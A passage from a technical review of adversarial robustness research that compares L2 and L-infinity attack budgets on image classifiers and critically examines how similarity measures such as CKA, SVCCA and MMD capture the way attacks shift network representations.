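which for large d is close to √(2/(πe)) × ε√d, or 0.48 × ε√d. The equal-volume ball therefore reaches a little less than halfway to the cube's corners. For 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its radius is about 0.84. For 4/255 on ImageNet it is about 2.95, so the customary L2 budget of 3.0 almost matches it, while the customary 0.5 on CIFAR-10 falls well short.

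The choice can change a conclusion. Goodfellow compared the norms on handwritten digits and found that an L2 radius of 3.96 lets a 3 turn into a 7, while an L-infinity limit of 0.14 does not. Fawzi and colleagues object that the L-infinity cube with that limit fills only a tiny part of the L2 ball's volume. Equal volume requires a limit of about 0.3, roughly twice as large. They still think L-infinity is probably the better norm for digits, but Goodfellow's comparison could not have shown this.

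Two sets of equal volume need not contain the same perturbations. In two dimensions, a disc and a square of equal area share about 91% of it. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, Araujo calculates that a ball and a cube of equal volume share at most e^(−29.76) of it, or about one part in eight trillion. The overlap is so small because almost all points in the cube are about 32ε from the centre, while the ball's radius is only about 27ε.

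This result concerns random points, but attacks don't pick points at random. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of the L2 PGD perturbations at a budget of 0.83 satisfied the L-infinity limit of 0.031, and none of the L-infinity ones satisfied the L2 limit. This agrees with the volume argument, but PGD usually pushes a perturbation to the edge of its own limit. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that works, 70% of the perturbations satisfied both limits for an ordinary network, and 29% did after L-infinity training.

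The volume argument can also fail in the other direction. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) notes that in high dimensions, at the budgets it uses, most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L-infinity ball, yet none of the perturbations found by L1 attacks were inside it. Shared volume is therefore a poor guide to whether two attacks find similar perturbations.

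Volume is also very sensitive to small changes in the budget. In 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. Equal volume is best treated as a rule for choosing a radius, since nothing suggests that an attacker's power is proportional to volume. Even at equal volume, the L-infinity attacker can move an input about twice as far in L2 distance as the L2 attacker can.

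Even so, halving the mismatch seems to matter a good deal. At equal volume, Araujo and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network was 43% accurate under L-infinity PGD and 37% accurate under L2 PGD, so the L2 attack did more damage. Garaev and colleagues' L-infinity-trained network showed the reverse, misclassifying 44% of images under the L-infinity attack and only 10% under the L2 attack. Differences in the networks and training procedures could account for part of this reversal. But the L-infinity budgets were nearly identical, at 0.031 and 0.03, while Araujo and colleagues' L2 budget was more than three times as large as Garaev and colleagues', so the ranking of the two attacks may depend more on the L2 budget than on anything else.

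### Matching the outcome

Another approach is to adjust the budgets until both attacks succeed equally often. Duhme and colleagues did this by choosing each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. With the success rate fixed, the experimenter can compare how long the perturbations are or how far they move the representation, but can't test which attack succeeds more often.

The target success rate has to be well below 100%. Once an attack fools the network on every image, a larger budget can push images further past the decision boundary without changing the success rate. On an ordinary network, both of Araujo and colleagues' equal-volume attacks reduced accuracy to zero, although their average lengths were 0.83 and 1.40. Two attacks that both succeed on every image may therefore differ greatly in what they do inside the network.

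Two attacks with equal success rates can also fool the network on different images. Comparing their average effects would then mix the effect of the norm with the effect of the images. Comparing them only on images where both succeed removes this problem, though such images are probably easier to attack than most.

An experimenter can avoid setting budgets by searching, for each image, for the smallest perturbation in each norm that changes the label. Both perturbations then stop just past the decision boundary, and their sizes can vary. Those sizes are in different units, so each perturbation needs to be measured in both norms. The search must also work equally well in both. According to Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner's attack exists for both norms but works clearly better in L2. A weak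 L-infinity search would return perturbations that are too large and make the network look more robust in that norm than it is. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses one method for L-infinity, L2 and L1, which should reduce the problem.

Minimal perturbations are useful for studying distance to the decision boundary, but less so for studying what an attack does at its full budget, because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

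### Matching what people can see

Researchers usually defend the customary budgets by saying that people can't see the perturbations. Garaev and colleagues call their choice reasonable for this reason, and Araujo and colleagues describe 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.8 for L2 as the largest values that avoid visible changes on CIFAR-10. Both groups treat this as common practice and cite no experiment with observers. Their L2 budgets, 0.25 and 0.8, differ by a factor of more than three. If both are invisible, invisibility doesn't determine the budget, and one invisible perturbation may be closer than another to the point where a person would notice it.

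To match the budgets properly, one would show people clean and attacked images and raise each budget until people could tell the two apart at the same rate under both norms. This comes closest to the practical question, since an attacker who wants to avoid notice cares about what people see, not Euclidean length. The two attacks could still differ in Euclidean length, largest pixel change and success rate. The matched budgets would presumably depend on the image, the screen and how long people looked.

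Software measures of visual similarity are a partial substitute. Shirian and colleagues used LPIPS and DISTS, which estimate how different two images look from the activations of trained networks. For one L1 attack on ImageNet, capping each entry of the perturbation at 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the DISTS distance by 62%, while the attack kept 95% of its success. This suggests that spreading a perturbation out makes it less noticeable, which would favour L-infinity attackers. But the result concerns L1 attacks, which are unusually concentrated, and Shirian and colleagues don't take it as evidence about what people can see.

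### A comparison without a match

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, give an example of how far a comparison between L2 and L-infinity budgets can go wrong. They study systems that look for defects in manufactured goods by comparing a photograph with a few pictures of flawless items. They defended one such system and attacked it with 20-step PGD, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 64/255.

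Khan and Krawczyk mainly measure the chance that the system gives a defective item a higher anomaly score than a flawless one. Guessing would score 50%. On one standard collection of photographs, with four reference pictures, the defended system scored 97.7% without an attack, 93.6% under the L2 attack and 76.2% under the L-infinity attack. The order was the same on two other collections. They conclude that the L2 attacker is "structurally weaker" at "comparable nominal budgets".

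The L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation 97 times as long as the L2 budget of 64/255 does. The network divides each image into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image has 448 by 448 pixels. With three color values per pixel, the number of values, d, is 602,112, and √d is about 776. The L-infinity budget therefore allows an L2 length of up to 24.3, while the L2 budget allows 0.25. If the L2 attacker spread the budget evenly, each value would change by about a twelfth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. An L2 budget with the same volume as the L-infinity budget would be about 11.8, which is 47 times the L2 budget used.

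The L2 attack made only small changes to individual pixels because its budget was tiny for an image of that size. Khan and Krawczyk attribute the attack's weakness to the L2 limit itself, which they say spreads the perturbation over all pixels and prevents large changes to any of them. But their L2 budget would let the attacker change a single number by 64/255, eight times as much as the L-infinity budget allows. They correctly caution that the good result under the L2 attack reflects a weaker attack and not a special resistance to L2 perturbations. However, the experiment gives no evidence that an L2 attack of similar length would have been weaker.

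## How far does each attack move a network's internal representations?

Garaev and colleagues claim that L-infinity attacks disturb a network's representations more than L2 attacks do. Researchers can test this by passing clean images and their attacked versions through the same network and recording the activations at one layer. This gives two matrices, X for the clean images and Y for the attacked ones, with one row per image and one column per unit. There are several ways to reduce the difference between X and Y to a single number, and the choice can change which attack appears to have the larger effect.

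### Measures of distance

The most direct measure is displacement, the Euclidean distance between an image's clean representation hᵢ and its attacked representation hᵢ′, averaged over the images. Raw displacement depends on the scale of the activations. If one network's activations are all twice as large as another's, its displacements are twice as large too, though it may be no less stable. Normalised displacement corrects for this:

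normalised displacement = (mean of ‖hᵢ − hᵢ′‖₂) / (median distance between two clean images' representations).

A value of 0.1 means that the attack moves a typical image a tenth of the distance between two typical clean images. The measure doesn't depend on direction, so a move towards the decision boundary counts the same as an equally long move along it.

Nearest-neighbour recovery uses ranks instead of lengths. The recovery rate is the share of attacked images whose own original is among the ten clean images with the closest representations. Rescaling the whole space doesn't change this rate. However, the rate stays at 100% until images move past their neighbours, and it depends on the size of the image set, because a larger set has more potential neighbours nearby.

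Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the clean and attacked representations as two clouds of points. It uses a similarity function k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖₂²), which is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (mean k between clean points) + (mean k between attacked points) − 2 × (mean k between a clean and an attacked point).

If the clean and attacked representations have the same distribution, the three terms cancel, apart from sampling error. MMD does not depend on which attacked point came from which clean one, so an attack that only swapped the representations of two images would leave it unchanged.

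### Measures of similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) applied to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares the relationships among images. The experimenter subtracts the mean of each column from X and Y, then calculates the dot product between every pair of rows. This gives one table of similarities for the clean images and another for the attacked ones. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors, and can also be written as

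CKA = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (*SVCCA*; Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) finds directions in the two representation spaces along which the images' positions are correlated.

1. Subtract the column means from X and Y.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to each matrix. This finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the representations vary along them. Keep only as many as account for a fixed share of the variance.
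3. Find one direction in the reduced X and one in the reduced Y such that the images' positions along the two have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁.
4. Find the next most correlated pair, ρ₂, with each new direction uncorrelated with the earlier ones on its own side. Continue until one side has no directions left.
5. Average the correlations.

Both scores are designed to stay the same if an attack shifts every representation by the same vector, rotates the whole space or multiplies all the activations by a constant. SVCCA also stays the same if an attack stretches some directions more than others, apart from the effect of the stretching on step 2. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out that CKA would remain near 1 after a pure rotation, even if the individual vectors barely resembled their originals.

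These properties make sense for comparing two different networks, as Raghu and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues wanted to do. A network can store the same information in a rotated form, because its next layer can undo the rotation. But an attack on a single network leaves the next layer's weights fixed, so rotating the representations may well change the predicted labels.

Suppose the clusters for the ten classes have the same size and shape and are equally far apart. An attack moves every cat to where the dogs were, every dog to where the horses were, and so on through all ten. The network now mislabels every image, but images that were close together are still close together, so CKA and SVCCA are both 1. The overall distribution of representations is also unchanged, so MMD is about 0. Only displacement and nearest-neighbour recovery detect the attack. Real untargeted attacks tend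 to scatter the images of a class among several others, which does lower CKA and SVCCA, but a high score on either doesn't guarantee correct labels.

A low score can also mislead. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) describe four units that encode positions on a circle. Changing which positions the units respond to most can raise the similarity between neighbouring test points from 0 to 0.5, but a linear readout recovers the position perfectly in both cases.

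Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared pairs of L2-trained ImageNet models using CKA and three other measures. As the training budget rose, the models' representations became more similar, but their predictions agreed less often. By the measures that consider the whole space, representations were even more similar on images where two models disagreed than on images where they agreed. The study compared models rather than clean and attacked images, but its results suggest that similarity scores are a poor substitute for checking the labels.

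### The SVCCA results of Garaev and colleagues

Garaev and colleagues used SVCCA on an ordinary ResNet-50, one trained against L2 attacks and one trained against L-infinity attacks. For each attack, they generated attacked versions of a batch of 128 images and averaged the correlations between the clean and attacked representations. A lower average means the attack disturbed the representations more.

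| Attack | Ordinary | L2-trained | L-infinity-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, 0.25, 100 steps | 0.686 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| L-infinity PGD, 0.025, 100 steps | 0.587 | 0.751 | 0.822 |
| One-step L2, 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| FGSM, 0.025 | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0.837 |
| L-infinity PGD, 0.25, 5 steps | 0.460 | 0.532 | 0.598 |
| FGSM, 0.25 | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.411 |

In the first four rows, the L-infinity attack lowers the correlation more than the L2 attack on every network, whether the attack takes one step or a hundred. This holds even for the network trained against L-infinity attacks. Because of this result, Garaev and colleagues warn against testing only in L2.

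The difference between the norms is probably too large to be noise. When the researchers ran the L2 PGD attack with 1,000 steps instead of 100, the correlation on the L2-trained network rose from 0.981 to 0.989, although a longer search should disturb the network at least as much. This suggests random variation of about 0.01, whereas the gaps between the norms under PGD are 0.10, 0.23 and 0.17. But a single repeated measurement is only a rough guide to the noise, and the researchers don't report how much the correlation varies between batches.

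A batch of 128 images is still small for this method, because the last layer before the class scores in a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. Kornblith and colleagues show that canonical correlation cannot measure similarity meaningfully when a representation has more dimensions than there are images. Some combination of units can then reproduce almost any pattern across the 128 images, so every correlation comes out as 1. The scores in the table are below 1, so if they come from this layer, step 2 must have discarded some of the directions. Garaev and colleagues don't state which layer they used or how many directions they kept.

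The meaning of a score depends on how many directions the method kept. If the clean and attacked representations were unrelated, and the method kept k random directions from each, the average squared correlation would be about k/127, so the typical correlation would be about 0.40 for k = 20 and 0.63 for k = 50. A score of 0.587 could reflect substantial similarity or none at all, depending on k. If the method kept a fixed share of the variance, k may also have varied between attacks, since an attack can change how the variance is distributed. The small batch probably doesn't reverse the order of the two norms, but it makes the size of the gap between them hard to interpret.

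### Can length explain the SVCCA gap?

The L-infinity budget of 0.025 allows perturbations up to 5.5 times as long as the L2 budget of 0.25. Several patterns in the table are what one would expect if this extra length caused much of the gap.

The L2-trained network was trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The L2 test used half that budget and hardly changed the representation. The L-infinity test allowed a Euclidean length of up to 1.39, almost three times the training budget, so it isn't surprising that this test disturbed the network much more. An L2 attack of length 1.39 might have done the same.

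Increasing an attack's size without changing its norm also has a large effect. When the FGSM budget rises from 0.025 to 0.25, the correlation falls by about 0.43 on both adversarially trained networks. That drop is roughly twice the gap between the one-step L2 attack and FGSM at 0.025 on the L2-trained network, and almost three times the gap on the L-infinity-trained one. The comparison is only approximate because the budget increases tenfold rather than 5.5-fold, but it shows that size alone can produce differences as large as those between the norms.

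How well the attack searches for a perturbation also matters. On the ordinary network, going from one L2 step to 100 lowers the correlation by 0.147 at the same perturbation budget. Switching from L2 PGD to L-infinity PGD lowers it by only 0.099, even though the L-infinity perturbation can be several times as long. The L2 attack may already have disturbed the ordinary network so much that the correlation had little room to fall further.

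SVCCA is also hard to use for judging danger, because an attack that fools a network more often can change its representations less. At the large L-infinity budget of 0.25, PGD reduced the L2-trained network's accuracy to 6%, compared with 13% for FGSM, but the correlation between clean and attacked representations was higher under PGD, at 0.532 compared with 0.346. The L-infinity-trained network shows the same pattern, with accuracies of 5% for PGD and 19% for FGSM, and correlations of 0.598 and 0.411.

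Garaev and colleagues also describe their result as evidence that L-infinity attacks cause the most "dispersion" and open a "huge gap" between clean and attacked representations. SVCCA can't show either, because it measures correlation, not distance, so two representations could be far apart and still have a score of 1.

### Two-dimensional pictures

Garaev and colleagues also plotted a ResNet-18's representations of CIFAR-10 images. They reduced the 512 dimensions to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most. In the ordinary network, each class of clean images forms a cluster. Under 20-step PGD the classes mix, and Garaev and colleagues report the most mixing for the L-infinity attack. In the adversarially trained networks, some classes, such as automobiles and trucks, remain clustered under attack, but their clusters lie closer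 to each other than they do for clean images.

The plots are useful illustrations but weak evidence about the effect of the norm. Ten equally spaced clusters need nine dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot can make separate classes appear to overlap. The plots of adversarially trained networks show the L2-trained network under the L-infinity attack and the L-infinity-trained network under the L2 attack, so any difference between them could come from the training or from the attack. Only the ordinary network is shown under both attacks, and the captions omit the attack budgets.

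### Forty-eight small networks

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne directly measured how far attacks move representations. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and measured representations at the 64-unit layer. They trained three networks on clean images and 45 against single-step attacks, with three training runs for each combination of three attacks and five budgets.

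The three attacks are the L2 step, FGSM (the true L-infinity step), and the weak step discussed earlier, which follows the gradient divided by its largest entry. Ismalej and colleagues call this weak step the L-infinity attack, but "rescaled-gradient attack" is a clearer name. At the middle budget, the three attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Budget | Mean applied length | Loss of accuracy, ordinary network |
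|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 0.67 | 23.2 points |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 16.8 points |
| Rescaled gradient | 8/255 | 0.16 | 5.5 points |

Longer perturbations do more damage. The perturbations are also shorter than the budgets allow. FGSM could reach an L2 length of 0.88 if it changed all 784 pixels by 8/255, but it can't make a black pixel darker or a white pixel lighter. Its average L1 norm implies that it changed only about 455 pixels.

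Ismalej and colleagues found that the defences ranked in opposite ways by accuracy and by how far their representations moved. When each network faced the attack it had trained against, the networks trained on the rescaled gradient seemed the most robust, losing 4.4 points of accuracy at the middle budget, compared with 10.5 for the FGSM-trained networks and 11.2 for the L2-trained ones. But averaged over all three attacks, the representations of the rescaled-gradient networks moved furthest at the middle budget and above, and those of the FGSM-trained networks moved least.

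Much of this disagreement comes from the unequal tests. The rescaled-gradient attack lowers an undefended network's accuracy by only 5.5 points, so a loss of 4.4 points to it is weak evidence of robustness. When all the networks are tested with FGSM at the same middle budget, the FGSM-trained networks lose 10.5 points, the L2-trained networks 12.3 and those trained on the rescaled gradient 15.3. Accuracy then gives the same ranking as geometry, as Ismalej and colleagues observe.

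Even under the same attack, accuracy loss and displacement still differ somewhat in how they rank the benefit of each defence. At the largest budget, FGSM lowers accuracy by 85.6 points on an ordinary network, 72.1 on a network trained on the rescaled gradient, and 32.6 on an FGSM-trained network. Training on the rescaled gradient therefore gives about a quarter of the protection that FGSM training does, but more than half of the reduction in normalised displacement, which is 0.414 on the ordinary network, 0.300 after rescaled-gradient training and 0.206 after FGSM training. A defence can thus reduce how far representations move while many of them still cross the decision boundary.

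Ismalej and colleagues calculated their headline geometric results from a three-dimensional embedding of the clean and attacked representations, rather than from the original 64 activations. They made the embedding with M-PHATE, which builds a graph that links similar images, and links each attacked image to its original, then compresses the graph to a few dimensions. For ordinary networks under FGSM at 16/255, the recovery rate is 87% in the original 64 dimensions but only 25% in the embedding, probably because compression crowds together images that the other dimensions would keep apart. The original activations therefore seem the better guide to how far an attack moves a representation.

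### Displacement per unit of length

Ismalej and colleagues report both applied lengths and raw displacements for the same experiment, so we can roughly correct for length. The figures below are for the FGSM-trained networks at the lowest budgets, 2/255 and 0.125.

| Attack | Displacement | Mean applied length | Displacement per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.871 | 0.169 | 5.1 |
| L2 | 0.751 | 0.097 | 7.8 |
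| Rescaled gradient | 0.289 | 0.041 | 7.0 |

FGSM moves the representation furthest in total, but about a third less than the L2 attack per unit of perturbation length. The L2 and rescaled-gradient attacks move it by similar amounts per unit length, as expected, since both follow the gradient. This order agrees with the first-order argument about the loss, in which a step in the sign direction increases the loss less than an equally long step in the gradient direction.

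Ismalej and colleagues don't say which network they used to measure the applied lengths, and the lengths probably differ somewhat between networks. The direction of the result is still fairly safe. An L2 perturbation can't be longer than its budget of 0.125, so the L2 attack must achieve at least 6.0 per unit of length. FGSM would match that only if its average length were 0.145 or less, about 14% below the reported value.

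A second check, on the ordinary networks, uses MMD, which for small shifts grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved. FGSM perturbations at 8/255 have a mean length of 0.67 and produce an MMD of about 0.051 in the original activations. L2 perturbations at 1.0 have a mean length of 0.76 and produce an MMD of about 0.064. The L2 perturbations are 14% longer on average, but they shift the activations 25% further. The percentages are almost the same at the next pair of budgets, 16/255 for FGSM and 2.0 for the L2 attack.

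After the correction for length, the L2 attack's advantage in MMD is only about 10%, no larger than the variation between training runs. The data suggest that, at equal length, the two attacks are about equally disruptive or the L2 attack is somewhat more so. But these are very small networks, trained on few images and attacked in a single step. PGD on a deep network could behave differently, because repeated steps can exploit curvature that one step misses. Ismalej and colleagues say that a further study could match the attacks by applied length.

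### Brain models at nearly equal lengths

McNeal and Ratan Murty attack models that predict brain responses to photographs. To build each model, they fit a linear function that uses the activations at one layer of an image network to predict the response of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue in a scan. They then perturb the image to change the predicted response as much as possible, using L2 and L-infinity budgets that allow perturbations of about the same Euclidean length. Because the prediction is a linear function of the network's representation, it can change only if the representation moves.

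The study tested 14 networks with ordinary training: eight convolutional networks, three vision transformers and three models trained on images with text, including a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. It also tested adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Across all models, people and brain regions, the changes caused by the two attacks correlated at 0.97. In both norms, small perturbations strongly affected the ordinary models, adversarial training reduced the effect, and attacks on one ordinary model had little effect on others. The order of the models from most to least sensitive differed slightly between the norms.

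The correlation shows that the voxels and models most sensitive to an L2 attack are usually also the most sensitive to an L-infinity attack. It does not show that the attacks are equally strong, because it would be just as high if the L-infinity attack always changed the prediction by twice as much. Large differences between models could also produce a high correlation, even if the effects of the two attacks differed considerably within each model.

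To first order, the effect of an L2 attack is proportional to the gradient's L2 norm, and the effect of an L-infinity attack is proportional to the gradient's L1 norm. A correlation of 0.97 would then mean that the ratio of these norms, which describes how evenly the gradient is spread, varies little compared with the gradient's overall size. This is some evidence that L-infinity attacks don't find a weakness that L2 attacks miss, but it is indirect, because the predicted brain response depends on only some directions in the representation and an attack may move the representation far in others.

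### Changes from layer to layer

How much an attack changes a network's representations also depends on the layer. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare representations of clean and attacked images throughout several networks. They ran 20-step L-infinity PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 on two subsets of ImageNet. In ordinary networks, the attack hardly changed the representations in the early layers, in some cases through the first third of the network. CKA then fell to nearly zero by the final layer. In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers.

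An attack can therefore seem to have a small or large effect depending on which layer is measured, which is another reason the SVCCA scores of Garaev and colleagues are hard to interpret without knowing the layer. The fall in CKA near the output also partly reflects the attack's success. Cianfarani and colleagues found that pairs of images from the same class contribute more to CKA in deeper layers, where the classes form clusters, so CKA there has to fall if an attack scatters a class among the others.

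Cianfarani and colleagues also compared L2-trained and L-infinity-trained networks on clean images, with training budgets of 1 and 8/255 respectively. Both networks classified about 86% of clean images correctly, and about 46% of images under the attack they had trained against. The pattern of CKA scores between the two networks was strikingly similar to the pattern between networks trained in the same norm, whereas changing the budget within a single type of attack drastically altered the deeper layers. So when the two defences are about equally successful, the size of the training attacks seems to affect the representation more than their norm does. CKA could have missed some differences, since, as they acknowledge, it can fail to reflect the removal of components that are important for accuracy.

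*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) compared supervised learning, which uses labels, with contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. With both methods, clean and L-infinity PGD-attacked images had very different representations after standard training and similar ones after adversarial training. Networks in which these representations were more similar in the layers near the end were also more robust.

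In transformers, the largest changes may occur in the middle layers. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare CLIP's image encoder before and after several kinds of adversarial fine-tuning. The scores fell most sharply from layer 4 to layer 8, especially for methods that used larger budgets. Because the scores measure how training changed the encoder, not how far an attack moves an image's representation, they don't contradict the finding that attacks on convolutional networks do most of their damage near the output.

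## Why might L-infinity perturbations disturb representations more?

At the customary budgets, L-infinity attacks change a network's representations more than L2 attacks do. The simplest explanation is that L-infinity perturbations have a larger L2 norm. Other possible causes are the way a network adds up weak evidence, flaws that training leaves in its weights, and features that overlap within a layer. Researchers mostly proposed these mechanisms to explain why adversarial attacks work at all, so they don't necessarily explain why L-infinity attacks would have a larger effect. The best way to find out is to compare what each mechanism predicts for two attacks whose applied perturbations have the same L2 norm.

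If length is the whole explanation, the gap should disappear once the lengths match. It could also reverse. At equal length, a step in the sign direction typically raises the loss only about 80% as much, to first order, as a step in the gradient direction, and FGSM moved the representations of small digit networks less per unit of length than the L2 attack did. If L-infinity attacks still disturbed representations more at equal length, curvature might be the reason. The advantage might also be limited to the representation, because an attack that raises the loss less can still move the representation further in directions that don't affect the class scores.

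### Many weak features

A classifier can be very accurate by combining many features that are almost useless individually. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how relying on such features makes it vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. In the paper's model of the data, most features are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 and a small mean in the direction of the true class.

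Suppose there are 1,000 such features, each with a mean of 0.06. A single feature has the right sign only 52% of the time. The sum of all 1,000 has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of √1,000, or 31.6, so its mean is 1.9 standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sum is right about 97% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.12 towards the wrong class, each mean changes from 0.06 to −0.06, and accuracy falls to about 3%.

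The attack has an L-infinity norm of only 0.12, about an eighth of a feature's standard deviation. Its L2 norm is 0.12 × √1,000 = 3.8, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes. An attack with an L2 norm of 0.12 could shift each feature by only 0.004, and accuracy would stay at about 96%. The gap between the two norms grows with the number of features. With 4,000 features of mean 0.03, the classifier is still 97% accurate and the attack's L2 norm is still 3.8, but its L-infinity norm halves to 0.06.

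The L-infinity attack is no stronger here than an L2 attack of the same length. The classifier gives every feature the same weight, so all the gradient's entries are equal and the sign step points in the same direction as the gradient step. An L2 attack of length 3.8 therefore makes exactly the same change. If the features had unequal means, the best classifier would weight them unequally, and the L2 attack would be stronger at equal length. For example, if half the means were 0.08 and half were 0.02, a sign step would achieve 86% of the gain of a gradient step of the same length.

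The full model of Tsipras and colleagues also has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the class, say, 95% of the time. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier must also use the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any such classifier is at most 19% accurate against an L-infinity attacker who can reverse the weak features' means. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) uses a similar model, in which the optimal classifier is more than 99% accurate on clean data but less than 0.2% accurate under such an attack.

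Adversarial training in L-infinity produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature. It is 95% accurate, with or without an attack, as long as the L-infinity budget is below 1. But an L2 attacker with a budget of 3.8 could defeat it, because reversing the strong feature's sign takes a change of just over 1. At matched length, the L2 attack is therefore more dangerous to this classifier than the L-infinity attack.

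### Dense mixtures in the learned features

Garaev and colleagues suggest that L-infinity attacks do more damage because they change every pixel by the maximum amount, and so exploit "dense mixtures" in the network's features more uniformly. They add that L2 attacks may be closer to the kind of perturbation that adversarial training removes. They make both suggestions in their discussion and test neither experimentally.

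The idea of dense mixtures comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, who assume that every image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ.

The patterns are the columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each entry of z gives the strength of one pattern in the image, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, where k is smaller than √d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z.

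They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network on such data produces many neurons whose weights are, up to constant factors,

w ≈ M_j + (k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other patterns).

The first term is a pure feature, which detects one pattern. The second, the dense mixture, hardly responds to clean images because each image contains only a few of the patterns. Its response per unit of image length is roughly k/d at most, where d is the number of patterns. But if a perturbation contains a little of every pattern, the mixture's small responses to them add up to about k/√d per unit of length. This is √d times as large, or 100 times if there are 10,000 patterns.

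Gradient descent creates these mixtures because it keeps moving each neuron's weights in directions that correlate with the label, and the weighted sum of all the patterns is always one such direction. Training on clean images doesn't remove the mixtures, even with infinitely many images. Adversarial training supplies images that do trigger the mixtures, so it removes them while changing the weights only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "purification." In their setting, unlike in the weak-features model, a network can be both very accurate and robust, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

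The theory supports the suggestion of Garaev and colleagues less than it may seem to, because a mixture that is dense in the dictionary of patterns is not necessarily dense in pixels. If each pattern were a wave covering the whole image, the waves could add up to a single bright pixel, which an L-infinity limit would largely rule out. If each pattern covered only a small patch, a dense mixture would cover the whole image. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem on L-infinity attacks is closer to the second case, because it assumes a limit on how widely each pattern can spread over the pixels.

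Even in that case, L2 attacks can exploit the mixtures. The proof that ordinary training leaves a network vulnerable in L2 uses a perturbation that points along the mixture. An L-infinity attack that changes every pixel equally can only approximate that direction, unless the mixture is equally strong at every pixel. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that training against one-step L2 attacks makes the network robust, on nearly all inputs, to every perturbation up to the training length, including L-infinity perturbations of that length. So the theory predicts that an L2-trained network has no special weakness to L-infinity attacks at matched length, if that length is within the training budget.

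Their experiments on CIFAR-10 don't suggest a special role for L-infinity either. An ordinary ResNet-34 was 93.9% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under each of four attacks, two in L-infinity (4/255 and 8/255) and two in L2 (0.5 and 1). Adversarial training against each attack raised accuracy under that attack to 61.4% and 45.7% in L-infinity and 59.8% and 42.3% in L2. These figures can't be used to rank the norms, because the L2 attacks also added random noise to the images. But pictures of what activates units deep in the network became clearer after training against any of the four attacks, especially the stronger ones.

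Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how many of a robust network's features are needed to reconstruct a perturbation. Perturbations made against ordinary networks needed more features than those made against robust networks, as the theory predicts. Most of the paper's experiments used an L2 attack, so L2 perturbations also seem to be dense in this sense.

The proofs cover two-layer networks and artificial data. Allen-Zhu and Li expect the mixtures in networks trained on natural images to have more structure. Later researchers still use the theory. For example, *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the same formula for the weights to explain how clean training can help adversarial training.

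### Features that share directions in a layer

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it means that activating one feature partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attacks exploit this interference.

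They first used an artificial task in which an input consists of several groups of numbers and the label is the group with the largest sum. The network has to pass the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are groups. The right answer is easy to calculate for any input, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

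The layer's geometry determines the best L2 perturbation, which should change each input number in proportion to the dot product of that input's direction in the layer and the difference between the target and source classes' directions. PGD perturbations matched this prediction closely, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions. When the layer had one dimension per class, no attack succeeded in 1,000 attempts at each budget. In a two-dimensional layer, robust accuracy at the largest budget fell from 100% with two classes to 25% with eight.

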